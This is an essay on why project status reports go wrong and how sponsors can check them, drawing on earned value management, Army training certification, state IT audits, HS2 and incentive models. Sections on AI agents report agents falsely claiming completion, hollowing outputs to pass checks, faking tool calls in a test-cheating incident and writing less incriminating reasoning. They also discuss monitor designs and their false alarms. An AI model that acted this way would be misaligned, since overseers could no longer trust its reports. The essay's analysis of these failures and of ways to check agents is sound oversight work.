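The part of the theory about hidden information therefore fits AI agents well, but the part about self-interest may not fit at all. A user can uncover hidden information by reading the record of the agent's work, without first deciding whether the agent is self-interested. The list of actions in that record should remain useful, but the model's written reasoning may become a poorer guide to why it misreported. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and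 less likely to include anything incriminating.

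## Asking for evidence of completion instead of percentages

Nobody keeps an execution record of a programmer's day, so the sponsor of the hospital's booking system has to ask how the work is going, and the easiest answer is a percentage. If the sponsor asks to see a passed test instead, the project manager will find it harder to give a wrong answer, whether by mistake or on purpose. This is a sensible first remedy because it doesn't require changing anybody's incentives.

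### Why a project stays at 90 percent

Many software projects reach "90 percent complete" roughly on schedule and then stay there for months. Abdel-Hamid (1988) studied this pattern in *Understanding the "90% Syndrome" in Software Project Management*, using a computer simulation of software development with a NASA project as the case. In the simulation, two factors together produced the syndrome. The work was underestimated, and progress could not be measured precisely because so little of it was visible.

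Suppose a programmer expects to need ten weeks for the link to the patient records, but it will really take twenty. At first she has little to measure, so she reports the share of the ten weeks that she has used. From week nine on, she finds a new fault whenever she fixes an old one, and each week she sincerely believes that one more week will be enough. She now divides the weeks she has worked by that number plus one. If her real progress is steady, her reports look like this:

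| Week | Reported | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 45% |
| 14 | 93% | 70% |
| 19 | 95% | 95% |

For ten weeks she reports between 90 and 95 percent without lying. Her report in week 19 is correct, but the sponsor cannot tell it from the others. She would have reported 45 percent in week nine if she had correctly estimated that the work would take twenty weeks. A good measure of progress would have shown her in week five that she had done only a quarter of the work.

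A simulation can show that these two causes are enough to produce the syndrome, but other causes may contribute on real projects. A manager who knows about a delay may also report 90 percent, because it makes the work sound nearly finished and nobody can check the figure.

### Earned value with and without partial work

Spending figures can mislead a sponsor as badly as percentages. GAO's *What EVM Is* (EVM is earned value management) gives the example of a contract to lay four miles of railway track in four weeks for $4 million. After three weeks the contractor has spent $2 million, which looks like a saving, but it has laid only one mile. At this rate the track will cost $8 million and take twelve weeks.

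Earned value management catches this by comparing three amounts of money. GAO's *Contract Performance Reports* defines them under older names, but most textbooks now use these:

- **Planned value** is the budget for the work that the plan says should be complete by now ($3 million for the railway).
- **Earned value** is the budget for the work that is actually complete ($1 million).
- **Actual cost** is what that work has cost ($2 million).

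The *cost performance index* is earned value divided by actual cost. For the railway it is 0.5, so each dollar spent has produced 50 cents' worth of work. The *estimate at completion* is a forecast of the total cost. A common formula, given in GAO's *Project Future Performance*, divides the budget for the remaining work by the cost performance index and adds the actual cost so far, which gives $3 million ÷ 0.5 + $2 million = $8 million.

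The calculation is only as accurate as the earned value, which on a software project depends on somebody's judgment of how much work is complete. Suppose a project has ten deliverables, each with a budget of £100,000. The team has finished five, reports the other five as 90 percent done, and has spent £900,000. According to the plan, it should have finished nine by now.

| | Counting partial work | Counting only finished work |
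|---|---|---|
| Planned value | £900,000 | £900,000 |
| Earned value | £950,000 | £500,000 |
| Actual cost | £900,000 | £900,000 |
| Cost performance index | 1.06 | 0.56 |
| Estimate at completion | £947,000 | £1,800,000 |

In the first column, the project is slightly ahead of schedule and will cost less than its £1 million budget, while in the second it is far behind and will cost nearly twice the budget. The £853,000 difference in cost depends entirely on whether the sponsor believes five reports of "90 percent".

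The second forecast can also be wrong, because it counts all £900,000 as spent on the five finished items. The sponsor can check this by asking what those items cost. If they cost £500,000, the team has spent £400,000 on the other five, and £1.8 million is probably too high. If they cost £800,000, or £160,000 each, the team has spent only £20,000 on each of the other five. Those five are then unlikely to be 90 percent done, and ten items at £160,000 would cost £1.6 million.

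The sponsor can also check whether a promise is plausible. Suppose the project manager still promises to finish within the original £1 million. If only finished work counts, the team must produce the remaining £500,000 worth of work with the £100,000 left, or £5 of work per pound. So far it has produced 56 pence of work per pound. GAO's *Analyze Performance* offers a rule of thumb that a forecast is too optimistic if it requires efficiency more than five percentage points above past efficiency.

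GAO has used such comparisons to challenge contractors' forecasts. The contractor for a US airborne laser predicted no overrun at completion, although its completed work had already cost almost $300 million more than budgeted. GAO forecast a final overrun of $400 million to almost $1 billion. Two contractors on the James Webb Space Telescope gave forecasts below the range GAO calculated from their own data. Those data also contained oddities, such as months with costs but no work. The contractors could explain these when auditors asked, but had not always documented them.

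According to research that GAO cites, the index usually changes by less than 10 percent once a program is 20 percent complete, and it tends to get worse. Forecasts based on it are therefore more often too low than too high. This pattern would not hold for a young project that counts only finished work, since its index starts low and should rise as the first large items are completed.

A contractor can also make itself look good by influencing the budget the client measures it against. It can assign too much of the budget to early tasks, so that it earns a lot of value in the first months and the shortage appears late. Or it can keep moving the budget to match what it has spent, which GAO's *EVM Process* calls a "rubber baseline". Some work, such as management, has no product and earns value simply because time passes. GAO advises a closer look if such work makes up more than about 15 percent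 of the budget.

### Choosing what counts as finished

Giving credit only for finished items means programmers can no longer choose what percentage to report. But it also makes a healthy project with a lot of work in progress look like a failing one, so GAO recommends the method only for tasks planned to start and end within one reporting period. The method also gives the team a reason to do the easy items first or to call an item finished too soon.

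A common compromise gives half the credit when an item starts and half when it ends. In the example, this gives an earned value of £750,000 and a forecast of £1.2 million, which looks reasonable, but the team would have earned the same credit for the five unfinished items on the day it started them. For longer items, it is better to give credit at observable steps. The link to the patient records might earn 20 percent of its credit for an agreed design, 40 percent for working with invented patients and the last 40 percent for working with real records.

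Small deliverables reduce the damage a wrong percentage can do. If the same project consisted of 100 items worth £10,000 each and five people were each working on one, £50,000 of credit would be in doubt instead of £500,000. GAO describes typical tasks as lasting four to six weeks. Modern Analyst's *Hey, Phil, how are you coming on that subsystem?* recommends pieces of one or two days, which the team tracks as done or not done.

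Planning and tracking small pieces of work takes time, and the count of finished pieces is misleading if the list is incomplete. A team can finish 95 of its 100 items and then discover 40 more. Pieces that work separately may also fail together, so the list should include connecting them and testing the result.

**Written acceptance criteria** define "finished" in advance. The hospital and the software company might agree that the link must transfer the allergies and medicines of 200 patients without an error, including patients last seen ten years ago, and that a hospital employee will run the test. A project manager who has tried only recently admitted patients then can't honestly report the link as complete. Someone has to write the criteria before the work starts, when neither side fully understands it, and renegotiate them when needs change. The criteria are most misleading when they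 omit something important. The link could pass with all 200 patients and still take a minute to load each record, and the company could fairly say it had delivered what the contract required.

**Demonstrations of working software** are the easiest evidence for a sponsor to understand. They can also reveal problems that the criteria don't cover, such as the slow loading. But the team has to prepare them, and may spend a week making the screens look good. The presenter also chooses what to show, so the sponsor learns more by choosing the patient on the day and asking a receptionist to make the booking. Even then, a successful booking is little evidence that the system is secure or can cope with 300 receptionists at once.

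All these measures leave the team less room to choose what to report. But they depend on someone certifying that an item is finished, and people can falsify the certification too.

### How US Army officers faked proof of training

In *Lying to Ourselves*, Wong and Gerras (2015) studied false certification in the US Army, where officers must confirm that their soldiers have completed a long list of mandatory training. Both were researchers at the US Army War College and former officers. They spoke with some civilians and scores of officers, including captains and majors at several bases, staff officers at the Pentagon, and former battalion and brigade commanders.

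Officers usually began the discussions with denials, but after about 20 minutes they would start to mention "checking the box" and then give examples more freely. One captain described squads of nine soldiers in which the smartest took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another walked in on his platoon sergeant printing certificates with people's names on them. A captain on deployment had to report training on preventing sexual assault. His unit gathered its platoons around their radios, told them "Don't touch girls", and counted that as the quarter's training.

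Wong and Gerras trace this behaviour to demands that nobody could meet. In a 2002 study, Wong reported that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Ten years later, Army inspectors visited 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could complete everything required of them. It was risky to admit this, because a commander who truthfully reported 85 percent would stand out among colleagues who all reported 100. So officers chose which requirements to meet and falsely reported meeting the rest.

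Most of the officers did not think of their false reports as lying. Wong and Gerras call the process *ethical fading*, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. An officer may feel uneasy about the first false signature but hardly notice the fiftieth. Ticking a box also feels less like a lie than telling a superior the same thing face to face. Officers justified false reports by saying the requirement was stupid or the report helped their soldiers. The recipients often knew the reports were false. Pentagon staff said nobody believed the compliance data, and one admitted he had sent inaccurate figures when he served in a unit.

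Some of the false reports concerned serious matters. After a bomb injured two lieutenants, a captain changed the recorded distance between one of them and the blast because he believed he was protecting his soldiers. He didn't want the lieutenant evacuated for a possible brain injury while the unit needed a leader. The officers also disagreed about which reports were trivial enough to falsify. Some thought it acceptable not to report a gun fired by accident, while others considered that a serious breach of discipline.

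Group discussions cannot show how many officers file false reports or how often, so Wong and Gerras's claim that most officers routinely lie goes further than their method allows. After one officer confessed, others may have felt free to speak honestly, or may have exaggerated to fit in. But officers had little reason to invent stories that made them look bad, and the count of training days does not depend on their honesty. If that count is roughly right, a company that reported full compliance must have skipped or shortened some of the training.

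The same thing could easily happen on a software project. A sponsor who demands signed proof for every two-day task may soon receive a complete set of signatures and learn nothing from them. The officers said they reported promptly and accurately when they understood the purpose, such as when they called for casualties to be evacuated. This suggests asking for proof only when it will affect a decision, and explaining which decision. For minor matters, Wong and Gerras recommend checking samples instead of collecting signatures. They also want senior leaders to cut the number of requirements and to accept an honest report of 85 percent.

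### Asking an AI agent for proof

Agents are poor at reporting their progress, but not in the same way as the programmer who is always at 90 percent. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, had agents handle simulated customer-service cases and end each message with a label for the current stage, from gathering information to complete. They compared each label with the simulated system's actual state. Labels from GPT-5.5 and the older GPT-4.1 were right at least 87 percent of the time before the agents acted and after they finished, but at most 11.5 percent in between.

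Most of the wrong labels in the middle of a task understated progress by naming a stage the agent had already passed. GPT-6 Astra labelled the middle of the task correctly every time, ignoring a formatting fault, but recognized completion in only 48 percent of cases. In a separate scripted test, Wang and colleagues removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system, and false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Some agents may have reported that their own part was over when the question was about the whole task. Reminding the agents to report helped only a little, and Wang and colleagues advise checking progress reports against the state of the task wherever possible.

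A user can ask for evidence that only finished work would produce. Suppose an agent is building the link to the patient records. The user can ask it to save the test results in a named file, give the exact command that produced them, and mark each requirement as "done", "not done" or "not checked". The last two options matter because, in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, agents hid more failures when the required format gave them no way to report one. The user, or a program that the agent does not control, should then run the command again. Test output that appears only in the final report is not enough, because a language model can write convincing output as easily as a convincing summary.

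The evidence also has to match the claim. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for managing coding agents, ties each piece of evidence to one claim and one version of the software, so a test result no longer counts once the agent changes the code. A test on the agent's own machine, a successful build and a check of the running service support different claims. For example, the link may pass its test while the hospital's server is still running last week's version.

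When the evidence is missing, *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) has the checker tell the agent exactly what is missing and test the next attempt independently. The failed attempt stays in the history, and after a set number of failures the case goes to someone else. This seems better than asking the agent whether it is sure, which gives it another chance to make the same claim.

There is little direct data on how much asking for evidence of completion reduces false reports. *Coati* (2026) tests an agent that operates phone apps, with and without an audit of its claims to have finished. Without the audit, 9 of 112 claims were false (8.0 percent). With it, 16 of the 299 accepted claims were false (5.4 percent). The rate was about a third lower with the audit, but with so few false claims, the difference could easily be due to chance.

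The audit also rejected 61 claims. The agent then completed 40 of those tasks and reported the other 21 as failures, which is what a user would want. But at the rate of false claims seen without an audit, three rounds of the test would have produced only about 27, so the audit may also have rejected some finished work.

Asking an agent to describe what it did is weaker than asking for proof. Smyth and colleagues told every agent to report how it had scoped its review, and most of the incomplete reviews still misled the user. They did not test agents without this instruction, so it may have helped somewhat.

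A list of opened files would have shown which files those agents skipped, but not how much they read of the files they opened. In 17.8 percent of the reviews where the agent opened every file, it read less than half of the text. The defects that the researchers planted were a better test. Agents reported a defect 83.2 percent of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8 percent of the time when they had not. A user could do the same by hiding a known error in the files before asking for a review, then removing it afterwards. If the agent reports the error, it has almost certainly read that passage, though perhaps not the rest.

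### When the agent passes the test and misses the purpose

One of the Army captains described an antenna that the Army tracked by a serial number on only one of its components. A unit could satisfy the auditors with a piece of plastic that carried the right number, even if it had no working antenna. Agents can pass checks in a similar way. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a study of automatic checks on agents' work, found 14 cases of what it calls "hollowing", in which a document kept its structure but lost its content. The check had looked only at the structure. If a user requires a report to have five headings and a table, an agent can meet that requirement without putting anything useful in them.

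*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes agents that were supposed to make changes in simulated personal apps but only looked up information, then claimed to have completed the task. AI judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. Checking the apps' databases would have shown at once that nothing had changed.

Even inspecting the result can fail if the inspection covers too little of it. In one of the *Coati* tests, a user told an agent to hide every listing marked as sold. The agent hid one of six and claimed to be finished. The other five were further down the page, so an audit of the final screen accepted the claim. In another run, an agent completed a similar task correctly, but the audit rejected it three times because no single screen could show all six items. The audit needed a record of what had happened to each listing.

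*Bounded Loops* recommends putting every requirement into the check, because a requirement that appears only in the instructions works only if the agent follows it. It also recommends testing the check on faulty work that the check's author did not invent. For example, before relying on the test of 200 patients, the hospital could ask a nurse to break the link in ways that would matter on a ward, and see whether the test detects the faults.

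An agent may also tamper with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite a review by METR, an outside evaluator, of an incident in which agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to inspect their records, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 records contained clear signs of faked tool calls. This case is extreme, and nobody has shown that agents do this in ordinary work, but it is a good reason to keep the execution record and any test results where the agent cannot edit them.

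## Independent checks of status reports

If a software company runs the acceptance test for the booking system it built for a hospital, the hospital's project sponsor has only the company's word that the system passed. An independent check is done by someone who doesn't need the project to look successful, such as an auditor, an outside consultant or an employee from another department.

### Setting up a check

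Whoever appoints the checker has some influence over her findings. If the software company chooses and pays a consultant, she may soften her conclusions in the hope of more work. On CONFIRM, management suppressed a consultant's negative report and fired the consultant. The sponsor is a better choice than the company to make the appointment, but the sponsor won the project's budget and may also prefer good news. For a large project, the hospital's board should probably appoint the checker.

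The hospital must also decide who receives the findings. A checker who reports only to the project manager helps her fix problems quickly, but also lets her hide them. The checker could instead show her a draft, so that she can correct factual errors, and then send the final version to the sponsor and the board on the same day. Outsiders may get less information than insiders. According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Sizewell C* (2026), shareholders in that new British nuclear power station will receive an independently verified update every six months. The committee, which examines public spending for Parliament, also wants clear public data and calls yearly reporting "totally inadequate" for such a risky project.

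A checker who sees only the status report can do little more than look for contradictions in it. If she also has test results, invoices and the list of known defects, she can compare the report with the work. Her check still depends on who supplied those records. GAO often saw more risk in federal IT investments than the agencies' own chief information officers did, but it worked from the agencies' lists of risks, so it could still miss a problem that nobody had written down.

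The last choice is whether the checker also gives advice. Programmers will probably show more to a checker who helps them. But if they repair the link to the patient records the way she suggests, she will later have to judge her own idea. The hospital can avoid this by hiring a separate adviser, at extra cost.

### The cycle of distrust

In the US state that Keil and colleagues studied, an oversight board could cut off a project's money, and a quality assurance team reviewed every monthly report for the board. The researchers interviewed 95 people over ten months, some more than once, and found misreporting on eight of the nine projects they studied.

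They attribute much of it to a cycle they saw most clearly in Project A, a system for the state's police, fire and rescue services estimated to cost over $100 million. The trouble began with an earlier project at the same agency. The agency's head of IT expected the board to object to the design, so she built the system without asking for certification. The board found out shortly before the launch and questioned her successor at a public meeting.

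Project A's managers believed that the board had treated their agency more harshly ever since. They complained that board members did not read their documents, asked about matters the documents already covered, and humiliated staff in public. These complaints illustrate the first step of the cycle, where people feel that scrutiny is unfair or useless.

They responded by telling the auditors as little as they could. At one meeting, an auditor asked whether the team had a schedule showing which counties would get the system next. A manager said no, although the team had already decided the order and lacked only the dates. The state's chief technology officer then called the agency, and the agency's head concluded that the team had no schedule at all.

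The auditors took such behaviour as a sign of incompetence or deceit. One board member called the managers "the biggest bunch of Pollyannas that I've ever seen", because they always promised a solution within a month. The auditors therefore asked more questions, and the board eventually withdrew its certification of the project and approved only a planning process. The managers already felt persecuted and presumably saw this as further persecution.

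Keil and colleagues think both sides acted rationally, given what they believed. The auditors had some good reasons for suspicion. The project was far behind its original timetable, and a member of the quality assurance team said it had installed the system in new offices after being told to stop.

The distrust extended beyond Project A. Two members of the quality assurance team rated their confidence in the reports of 33 projects over two months. Their ratings ranged from 40 to 90 percent, and the most common was 70 percent.

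### How the projects hid bad news

Project staff described five ways of keeping trouble from the auditors:

| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| Reporting a fact where few will notice it | Project I submitted a training plan that could not fit before the deadline, but did not list this as a risk |
| Reclassifying work or spending | Project D reported itself complete and moved 31 days of unfinished work into later phases too small for the board to oversee |
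| Redefining what is due | Project C released each version on time but left out promised functions |
| Choosing convenient numbers | One project reported contractors' pay at the budgeted $60 an hour, whatever it actually paid them |
| Avoiding the word "project" | Some agencies allegedly split work into pieces below the board's $500,000 threshold |

An auditor who checked the training plan from Project I would have found every entry correct. This may be why the auditors disliked the word "lying" and preferred to say people were withholding information. Project C's tactic works only if nobody compares the release with written acceptance criteria, and staff believed the auditors checked only whether something had arrived on the due date.

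The auditors had also learned to look for milestones that disappeared from one month to the next without explanation, and for intermediate dates that all moved while the final date stayed the same. Some teams reported planned hours instead of the hours they had worked. The auditors also distrusted reports that arrived at the last minute. They kept their list of more than 100 such checks from the agencies because they expected people to write their reports to fit it.

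They still missed a lot. Project F's team told them about a $500,000 data purchase but not that some of the money went to hardware and training. A quality assurance interviewee recalled the purchase and said the team had not tried to hide anything.

### Projects that avoided the cycle

Project E was the only one on which the researchers found no misreporting. Its staff had spent time with the auditors and agreed on what to report, and Keil and colleagues credit this understanding for the honest reports. At first the auditors did not know Project E's managers, so they insisted on attending the monthly steering meetings, which angered the managers. The managers may have seen little point in hiding things from people who sat in the room, or they may have had less bad news to hide, but one project is too few to tell. The article is also inconsistent. According to one passage, all nine projects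 showed at least part of the cycle, but according to another, Project E showed none.

Project D had an easy relationship with its auditors because they did not know it was moving unfinished work out of their sight, so they asked few questions. A sponsor should therefore not assume that a project with smooth audits is reporting honestly.

Tougher scrutiny seems to have worked on Project B. The agency had paid out half of the vendor's budget when the vendor had delivered only a tenth of the functions. After the auditors threatened to bring in an outside firm at the agency's expense, the managers changed their reports, and the auditors eventually eased off. Easing off may matter, because people have more reason to report honestly if they then face fewer questions.

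Keil and colleagues conclude that auditing can increase misreporting, but their interviews cannot establish this. They had no comparable projects without an audit, where staff might have hidden even more. A project's failure may also lead to both scrutiny and evasive reports, without either causing the other. On the older projects, people had to remember events from years before, and most of those who had left were not interviewed. The oversight board had sponsored the research and approached the agencies for the researchers, which could have made some staff cautious and encouraged others to complain. The state's public hearings may have made the conflict worse than it would be in a company. The study is good evidence that such a cycle can happen, but not of how often it does.

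The researchers suggest making audits fairer and more useful, holding regular discussions outside audits, and rotating staff between projects and auditing. Where the cycle has already begun, they suggest that each side reveal its techniques to the other. They did not test these suggestions, and the auditors feared that if checklists were open, staff would write reports tailored to them. A sponsor could publish what a good report contains but keep secret which items the checker will examine that month.

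### Why so many checks failed on HS2

High Speed 2 (HS2) was to be a railway from London to Manchester and Leeds. The British government cancelled the northern sections in 2023 and is now building only the first phase, from London to Birmingham. A government-funded company, HS2 Ltd, manages the work, and the Department for Transport oversees the company. These are the published cost estimates for the first phase, as given by Lovegrove (2026), in *Review of implications for the Civil Service and wider public sector*:

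| Year | Estimate in 2019 prices |
|---|---|
| 2012 | £20.5 billion |
| 2013 | £26.8 billion |
| 2020 | £44.6 billion |
| 2023 | £54 billion |
| 2024 | £66 billion |
| 2026 | £82.2 billion |

Each figure includes the highest allowance for unexpected costs at the time. The National Audit Office's *High Speed Two reset* (2026) puts the cost at £70.9 to £82.2 billion in 2019 prices, so the upper estimate has quadrupled from £20.5 billion in 2012. The report also gives a range of £87.7 to £102.7 billion, which adds past spending in the prices of the time to future spending in 2025 prices. Newspapers reported the £102.7 billion figure, but comparing it with £20.5 billion would wrongly suggest a fivefold increase.

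HS2 Ltd attributes 34 percent of the rise since 2020 to inflation, 32 percent to underestimation, 23 percent to inefficient work and 11 percent to changes in scope. The National Audit Office did not audit the company's calculations. False reports did not cause most of the increase, but the estimates were far too low for years even though many people had the job of checking them.

*Major Transport Projects Governance and Assurance Review* (Stewart, 2025) describes three "lines of defence" for checking work on the HS2 rail project. The teams doing the work checked it first, followed by a separate department of HS2 Ltd and then independent reviewers. The government also carried out its own reviews.

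Much of this checking relied on the same information. In 2019 a member of HS2 Ltd's board said the data in its papers formed "a veil behind which less good news becomes difficult to assess or even identify". A review two years later found the papers still unwieldy and inconsistent. According to Lovegrove, the government also based its decisions on this information, so its officials had the same trouble seeing the problems.

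HS2 Ltd also had no internal auditors of its own. It used a government agency whose work interviewees called "underpowered" and "superficial". The audits that Lovegrove could trace raised some relevant issues but missed the major problems with cost and schedule.

Stewart found that HS2 Ltd checked how its teams produced their figures more than it checked whether the figures were right. At the hospital, an auditor might similarly confirm that the project manager had used the correct form and got every signature, without asking whether four programmers could finish by June. Independent reviewers also looked mainly at plans. A panel reviewed the main construction contracts eight times before HS2 Ltd awarded them but only once afterwards, and those contracts became the largest source of overruns.

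In 2016 the Department for Transport appointed a team of outside specialists, known as the project representative, which at first mainly checked HS2 Ltd's work. Under a new contract in 2022, the team also had to advise the department and, on request, HS2 Ltd. HS2 Ltd then used some of the team's members as advisers when it renegotiated the main construction contracts, which surprised Stewart. The team had the equivalent of only six full-time staff, compared with four for Thames Tideway, a much smaller and simpler sewer project in London. Many of the team's recommendations led to no action, partly because neither the department nor HS2 Ltd took responsibility for them.

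Stewart wants the project representative to concentrate on advice, because the department needs help with solutions. Lovegrove describes the danger of leaving the role unclear. When experts from the government's infrastructure authority visited, project teams could not tell whether they had come to advise or to assess, assumed they had come to assess, and were less open. Both points seem right, but if the project representative becomes an adviser, the department will need someone else to check HS2 Ltd.

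The checks may even have given ministers false confidence. Before ministers approved construction in 2020, the department, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and outside contractors had tested the estimates. Officials told ministers that the budget could absorb the cost increases seen on 70 to 75 percent of comparable projects. Lovegrove thinks that comparison could not have been made reliably with the information then available. In January 2020, Lord Berkeley, the vice-chair of an official review panel, had published a dissenting report that estimated much higher costs, and his figures proved closer to the current ones. The panel rejected his figures, and there were good reasons to doubt his method.

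HS2 also shows some signs of a cycle of distrust. Stewart attributes the many layers of checking to a lack of trust, with each level of management wanting to verify decisions for itself. At least four other reviews overlapped with his. He writes that the number of reviews kept HS2 Ltd "in a continually defensive frame of mind", though he does not show that this made its reports less honest.

HS2 Ltd and the department have been changing these arrangements since January 2025. Under the old system, approvals could take up to nine months and rarely changed much. HS2 Ltd has now divided the railway into 21 projects and estimated each one, and independent experts examined the estimates while the work was under way. The National Audit Office calls the new approach reasonable but says the estimates will remain very uncertain until HS2 Ltd completes a more reliable baseline, due in spring 2027.

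In March 2025, HS2 Ltd had a backlog of nearly £5 billion in contractors' costs that it had not verified, with an average delay of 21 months. It audited the backlog that year, and by May 2026 the company and its contractors had identified about £500 million of spending that fell outside the contracts or lacked records. The auditors could check this spending by comparing payments with documents, which is much easier than judging a forecast for 2040.

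### Reading an AI agent's record

No human auditor can see everything a project team did, and the auditors in the US state had to infer it from milestones that disappeared. Someone checking an AI agent, however, can read its whole execution record. If the agent reports that it tested the link with 200 patients, the checker can find the command that ran the test, count the patients and read the result.

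An ordinary program can do the simplest checks, such as comparing the files an agent opened with those its report lists as reviewed. Judging whether a summary is fair requires a person or a second model. Reading many records would take a person a long time, so users will probably use models for most of this work.

A second model can check status reports well in clear cases. The AI judge that Xu and colleagues used almost always agreed with human volunteers. But the researchers had designed the tasks and knew the facts in each one, whereas someone checking ordinary work does not know in advance where the trouble is. Results are more mixed on everyday kinds of task, where the phone-agent audit in *Coati* and the AI judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* made mistakes.

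There is less evidence about human checkers. METR's reviewers caught some faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident, but that does not show what share of false reports a busy user would catch.

Even a good checker will raise many false alarms if false reports are rare. Suppose that 12 of an agent's 1,000 reports hide a failure, and that a second model catches 90 percent of these but also wrongly flags 3 percent of the honest reports. It will flag about 11 false reports and 30 honest ones. The user then has 41 reports to check instead of 1,000, and misses about one false report. But because about three out of four alarms are mistaken, the user may soon stop checking them carefully.

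Choosing a model to check reports raises the same question of independence as appointing a human checker. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5 judge its own reports as well as those of other models. A model may be lenient towards mistakes it would make itself, so a checker from another developer seems safer, although two developers' models can share a weakness. The user should also give the checker the original request and the record of the work, because a checker that sees only the final report has little to compare it with.

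The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A checker is therefore less likely to find a note from the agent admitting that it failed, so they have to rely more on commands, error messages and the state of the finished work.

### Whether agents react to being checked

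Project A's managers remembered how the board had treated their agency and became less open. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones cannot resent past treatment, and there is no good evidence that agents find audits unfair. The models that Xu and colleagues tested misreported more when told that nobody would check much, so a user should not loosen checks on an agent to encourage candour, though a sponsor might reasonably do so with an offended team.

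Agents can still behave defensively, like those that faked tool calls in the Hugging Face incident. They could do this without feeling mistreated, as long as they had learned that a convincing record would help them pass. Training a model against a weak checker could make such behaviour more common.

The people who run an agent can also bring back the cycle seen in human reporting. Suppose a second model keeps flagging an agent's reports because they contain the word "partial", and each flag takes up half an hour of an employee's time. She might tell the agent to avoid the word. The flags would stop, but the reports would become less informative, for much the same reason that agency staff in the US state tried to spend less time on their reports.

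Agents that keep notes between tasks might develop something closer to distrust. Researchers could test this by giving some of these agents a history of fair audits and others a history of unfair ones, then giving them all a task with a broken tool. If the unfairly audited agents disclosed the fault less often, users would need to consider how they treat an agent as well as how closely they check it.

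## Paying for early and honest bad news

Checks make bad news harder to hide, and a sponsor can also try to make it worth reporting. A project manager often loses a bonus and gains nothing by admitting that her project will probably fail. Levitt and Snyder (1997) used principal-agent theory in *Is no news bad news?* to work out how much she should be paid for admitting it.

In one model, a manager first decides how hard to work on a project, then privately sees an early sign of whether it will succeed. She reports this sign to the sponsor, truthfully or not, and the sponsor decides whether to cancel. Under the best contract, she earns most if the project succeeds, least if it fails without warning, and something in between if she gives a warning and the sponsor cancels.

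### The price of a warning

Suppose the hospital builds its booking system with its own staff and promises the project manager $100,000 if it succeeds. Halfway through, she runs a test whose result only she sees. The test has a 70 percent chance of going well if she has worked hard and a 40 percent chance if she has not. After a good test the project succeeds 90 percent of the time, and after a bad one 20 percent of the time.

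If she keeps quiet about a bad test, the project continues and she still has a 20 percent chance of the bonus. That chance is worth $20,000 on average. If she reports the test, the hospital cancels the project and she loses that chance, so the hospital must pay her at least $20,000 for reporting it.

The payment makes a bad test less costly for her, so she gains less by working hard. This table shows her average pay:

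| | If she works hard | If she does not | Gain from working hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital sees the test itself and pays nothing if it cancels | $63,000 | $36,000 | $27,000 |
| The hospital pays $20,000 for admitting a bad test | $69,000 | $48,000 | $21,000 |
| The hospital pays $50,000 for admitting a bad test | $78,000 | $66,000 | $12,000 |

If working hard means giving up evenings and weekends that she values at $24,000, she will work hard in the first case but not in the other two. To get her to work hard in those two, the hospital would have to raise the bonus and, with it, the payment for candour.

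The $20,000 payment is still a better deal than it looks in the table, because the hospital usually can't see the test. If the hospital never asked about the test and let every project run, she would still get $20,000 on average after a bad test, and her gain from working hard would also be $21,000. Paying for the admission therefore doesn't reduce her effort, and it lets the hospital cancel projects that would fail four times out of five.

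### Letting some losing projects run

Warnings cost more when bad news varies in severity. Suppose half of the bad tests leave a 40 percent chance of success and the other half leave none. Success would be worth $1 million to the hospital, and failure would cost it $750,000. A project with a 40 percent chance loses $50,000 on average, so the hospital would like to cancel it. But it must pay the manager $40,000 to report such a test result. A manager whose project has no chance can make the same report and collect the $40,000 too, so the gain from working hard falls to $15,000.

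If the hospital promises to cancel only hopeless projects, a token payment is enough, because the manager gains nothing by staying silent about a hopeless project. Her gain from working hard is then $21,000 again. Say she values her lost evenings at $18,000. The original bonus is then enough to make her work hard, and she earns $69,000 on average. To cancel both kinds of project, the hospital must raise the bonus to $120,000 and the payment for candour to $48,000, which brings her average pay to $90,000. It would spend an extra $21,000 per project to avoid an average loss of $7,500.

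Levitt and Snyder prove a general version of this. A sponsor who wants hard work should never cancel a project she expects to make money, and should let some projects run even though she expects them to lose money. She should spare those just below break-even, because cancelling them saves little.

Such a promise is hard to keep. By the time the manager reports a 40 percent chance, she has already done the work, and the hospital could save $50,000 by cancelling. If she expects this, she will want the higher payment before she admits anything. Levitt and Snyder find that a sponsor who cannot make a believable promise may do better not to seek warnings.

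The hospital can get around this problem by letting the manager decide whether to stop the project. It offers her a fixed sum for stopping, and she takes it when it is worth more to her than her remaining chance of the bonus. Levitt and Snyder also suggest that sponsors can limit their own interference, for instance by giving a team its own site and budget, or by being too busy with other projects to intervene. This conflicts with the advice to check projects closely, and a sponsor who has reason to suspect a false report should probably check anyway.

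A warning can also be useful without changing the project. The hospital might renew the licence for its old booking system as a fallback while work on the new one continues. The manager then keeps her chance of the bonus, so in the model her honesty costs the hospital nothing. But she also gains nothing by speaking up, and the model assumes that people with nothing at stake tell the truth. Many participants in Rosen and Tesser's deodorant study held back bad news though they had nothing obvious to lose, so a real manager might need some encouragement even here.

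Levitt and Snyder had no systematic data to test their model and relied on examples, such as honour codes that treat people more leniently if they come forward. The right reward would also differ between workplaces, since the prospect of reward or punishment affected Americans more than Singaporeans in the experiment by Tan and colleagues. The reward need not be cash, since a manager who will lose her post when the project ends may care more about a guarantee of another post.

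### Bonuses tied to targets

Few employers pay people for warning of problems, but many pay bonuses for hitting targets. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, argues that such bonuses reward managers for lying when they agree on a target and for manipulating their results afterwards.

Suppose the hospital pays the project manager $50,000 if the booking system is ready by the agreed date and nothing if it is late. While she and her superiors are negotiating the date, she has a reason to say she needs until September, even if she expects to finish in June. Her superiors know this and demand May, so neither side gives an honest estimate. If she is three days behind when the date arrives, she has the same reason to call the unfinished system ready as a contractor paid on completion. If she is certain to miss the date, further delay does not reduce her pay.

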